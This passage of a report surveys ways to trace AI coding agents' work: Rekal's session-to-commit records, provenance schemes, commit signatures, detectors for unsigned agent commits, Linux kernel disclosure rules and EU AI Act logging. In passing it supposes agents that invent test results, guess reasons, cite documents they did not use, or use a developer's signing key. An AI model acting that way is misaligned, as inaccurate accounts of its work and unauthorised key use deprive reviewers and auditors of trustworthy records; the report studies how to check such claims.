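Another design keeps the conversation itself. Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, describes a tool called Rekal, which works as follows:

1. When an agent makes a commit, Rekal reads the current session. It keeps what the developer and the agent wrote, the tools they used and the files they touched, and it marks the points where the developer stepped in to correct the agent.
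2. It removes passwords and other secrets and anonymises file paths.
3. It stores the rest with the commit's identifier. It doesn't copy the diff, because Git already has it.
4. When someone later asks why the project made a certain choice, a model gathers the relevant passages from all the sessions, looks up the diffs, and writes an answer that cites a passage and a commit for each claim.

With Rekal, the agent answers questions about what the code does now by reading the code, not old sessions. The sentence Xu and Wu added similarly gave existing code precedence over an outdated instruction file.

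Guo tested the fourth step on 15 developers' questions about a production system of about 50,000 lines. A model rated the material for each question as sufficient to answer it (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0). The average rating was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.97). On a second project that was mostly documentation, the average was 0.47.

The 0.83 covers all kinds of question. On the production system, "why" questions averaged 0.50, and the published averages imply that there were only three. A short description of the system's structure scored 1.00 on the same three questions, although Guo writes that such a description explains nothing about "why". Three questions are too few to show which method is better.

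Material that is sufficient to support a record can still be false. If the library's agent guessed the reason for the longer timeout, citing the session would show that the agent gave this reason at the time, but not that the reason was true. Guo relies on review and merging as an outside check, letting developers share a session only after its commit has been merged into the main version. But a reviewer can accept the code without checking the reasons given in the session.

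Guo attributes every failure in the test to missing material, except where a question was sent to the wrong method. Nobody had stated the missing answers in any recorded session, so better searching can't find them.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Rekal's basic link joins a whole session to a commit. Finer designs link single claims to the actions or outputs behind them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on this kind of provenance and proposes a common scheme that turns the log into a network of events, documents and claims. For the claim "All 212 tests passed", one link would record that the test command produced its output, and another that the output supports the claim. Logs often contain only the first kind of link, and an output can influence an agent's decision without justifying it.

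The scheme also records where each link came from:

- *Instrumented* links come from the program that runs the agent, which records them as events happen. The link from the test command to its output is of this kind.
- *Inferred* links come from a person or model who judges the log afterwards, for example by deciding that the output supports the sentence.
- *Declared* links come from the agent itself, as when it cites a notice from the payment company as its reason.

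Declared links are the weakest, because a model may cite a document that it didn't use or that doesn't support the claim. Everything an agent writes in a Lore message is declared. Rekal's link between session and commit is instrumented, but the citations in its answers are declared until someone checks them.

None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the review tests the whole chain from evidence to final claim. The descriptions of the reviewed logging and provenance systems also mention no protection against later changes to the logs, which matters when the company that ran the agent also holds the log. The review started from 15 works and followed citations, so it may have missed better systems.

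Git partly protects commit messages from unnoticed changes. It computes each commit's identifier from the files, the message and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old message changes the identifiers of that commit and all later ones. The identifiers don't show whether the message was true when it was written.

### What a name on a commit proves

A commit can carry several kinds of name, and most of them are plain text that anyone can type.

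- The author field shows what name the computer's settings contained, or what name someone entered for that commit.
- A "Signed-off-by" line is a person's statement about the contribution. In many projects it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which concerns the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It doesn't certify that the commit message is true.
- A "Co-authored-by" line shows that a person or a tool added another name. It doesn't show which part of the code or message that author wrote.

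A cryptographic signature is stronger because it shows that someone with a particular secret key approved this exact commit. But an agent on a developer's machine may be able to use the developer's key.

A missing agent signature is weak evidence that no agent was used. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code's users can replace its signature with any text and that Cursor's users can switch theirs off. The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. The researchers also describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. Its commits carried no agent's signature, and the contributor said AI had helped only with autocompletion. The maintainer closed the pull request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence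 doesn't show who was right.

If a model doesn't sign its commits, an auditor has no reason to ask for a session log. Developers also can't search the history for the model's commits if they later find that it often invents test results.

### Detecting unsigned commits

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a program can recognise agents' commits without the signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed five agents' signatures, and trained detectors to separate the agents' commits from human ones. On projects the detectors hadn't seen, the best ROC-AUC was 0.859, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

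However, agents had signed only 5.9% of the test commits. At a cutoff chosen beforehand, the detector found 49.7% of these, and 33.2% of its flags were right. In a project with 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, it would flag about 29 of the agent commits, miss the other 30, and wrongly flag about 59 commits by people. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because the researchers labelled every commit without a recognised signature as human, including any unsigned work by agents.

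The detectors relied mainly on the length of the message and the size of the change. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size and message length, the best ROC-AUC was only 0.600. A developer could therefore hide an agent's work fairly well by asking for short messages, and a colleague who writes long ones could be wrongly suspected of using an agent.

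Detection was also weak for agents missing from the training data. The type of detector that did best overall scored 0.524 on Claude Code when trained only on the other agents. A second type, which used measures such as message length, scored 0.702, but at its chosen cutoff it found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

Such a program can help decide which commits to look at first, but its flags are wrong too often to support an accusation. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that developers of agents record authorship when each commit is made, in signed data that remains after commits are squashed.

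### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds and fixes bugs must also state explicitly if it couldn't build or test a fix.

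The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* cover model-written commit messages, which kernel developers call changelogs. One listed example is a changelog that a generative AI tool wrote from the code change. Contributors should be open about which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. They should also include the prompts, or a summary of them if the session was long. Maintainers may reject a contribution if the submitter can't explain and defend it.

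These rules require a narrative account and a responsible person, but not automatic logs. They also don't require anyone to compare a generated message with the diff line by line, though a contributor who has to defend the message has good reason to.

The kernel's developers have had less success with a standard label. At first, contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model's version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM" in July, arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. About 10% of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 carried the line, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others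 ignored it. By early November, the requirement was gone from the documentation.

Enforcing the disclosure rule was a problem from the start. In the mailing list thread *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), one developer pointed out that contributors can deny using AI, since nobody can prove it, and that the rule then penalises those who are honest. Another replied that others will trust contributors less if they hide AI use after being told to disclose it.

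Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, but they agreed that the commit message doesn't need to include this, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post. They suggested putting it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes to reviewers. Cover letters don't normally become part of the Git history, so a later reader would have to find the email in an archive. The developers of Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, similarly require contributors to disclose AI help but forbid "assisted-by" lines and AI co-authors, as a developer noted in the kernel thread. Both arrangements help reviewers more than people auditing the code years later.

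### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs, but not of the work that produces commit messages. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. Companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

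These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For systems built into products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European association of leasing companies.

Writing software doesn't by itself make a coding agent high-risk. If an agent edits a program that ranks job applicants, Article 12 covers the program's operation, such as how it ranked someone, but not the session in which the agent changed the code.

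The Act's documentation rules cover something closer to project records. Annex IV requires suppliers of high-risk systems to describe relevant changes over the system's life and to provide test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A supplier could base that description on a changelog. The Act therefore requires automatic logs, a narrative account and the names of responsible people, each for a different purpose. None of these provisions deals specifically with changelogs or descriptions written by a model, but the supplier is responsible for the documentation regardless of who or what drafted it.

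### The cost of keeping raw logs

A session log can settle disputes that a summary can't, but it is harder to keep and use. Storage is probably the smallest problem. At about four characters per token, a long session of 800,000 tokens takes up roughly 3 MB, so 3,000 such sessions would fill about 10 GB. That fits easily on a disk but is awkward in a Git repository, which developers usually copy in full.

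Finding the right passage is harder. Guo tested several ways of searching about 1,400 sessions, scoring a search 1 if the right session came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. A plain word search of the raw logs averaged 0.005, because the logs are full of program output and duplicated text. The same search averaged 0.021 on the extracted conversation, and Rekal's standard search averaged 0.225.

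Giving an agent more of the history can also make its material worse. On 12 questions about the production system, the short description of the system's structure scored 0.63 for sufficiency, and adding passages from old sessions lowered the score to 0.29. The score was 0.50 when Rekal added passages only for high-confidence search results, which occurred for one question.

Logs are also a privacy risk. The library's developer might paste a member's name and payment record into the conversation to explain the failed payments. A filter that looks for passwords could easily miss these details. Once the log is in a shared Git history, removing them means rewriting that history and replacing every copy.

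Summaries avoid much of this. Stetsenko prefers them because a conversation can run to thousands of tokens, while a Lore message needs only about a dozen fields. Stetsenko contrasts Lore with git-ai, a tool that links each AI-written line of code to the original conversation. But a summary, like compaction, may leave out what a later reader needs.

A project can use both methods by putting a short account in the commit message and keeping the log elsewhere, with restricted access. If the message also contains a fingerprint of the log (a short code computed from its contents), an auditor can later confirm that nobody has altered the log without the project having to publish it.

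The project also has to decide how long to keep the log. For high-risk systems, the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs and ten years for technical documentation. If a project kept its coding agents' sessions for six months and their change descriptions for ten years, then for the last nine and a half years nobody could check the descriptions against the sessions.
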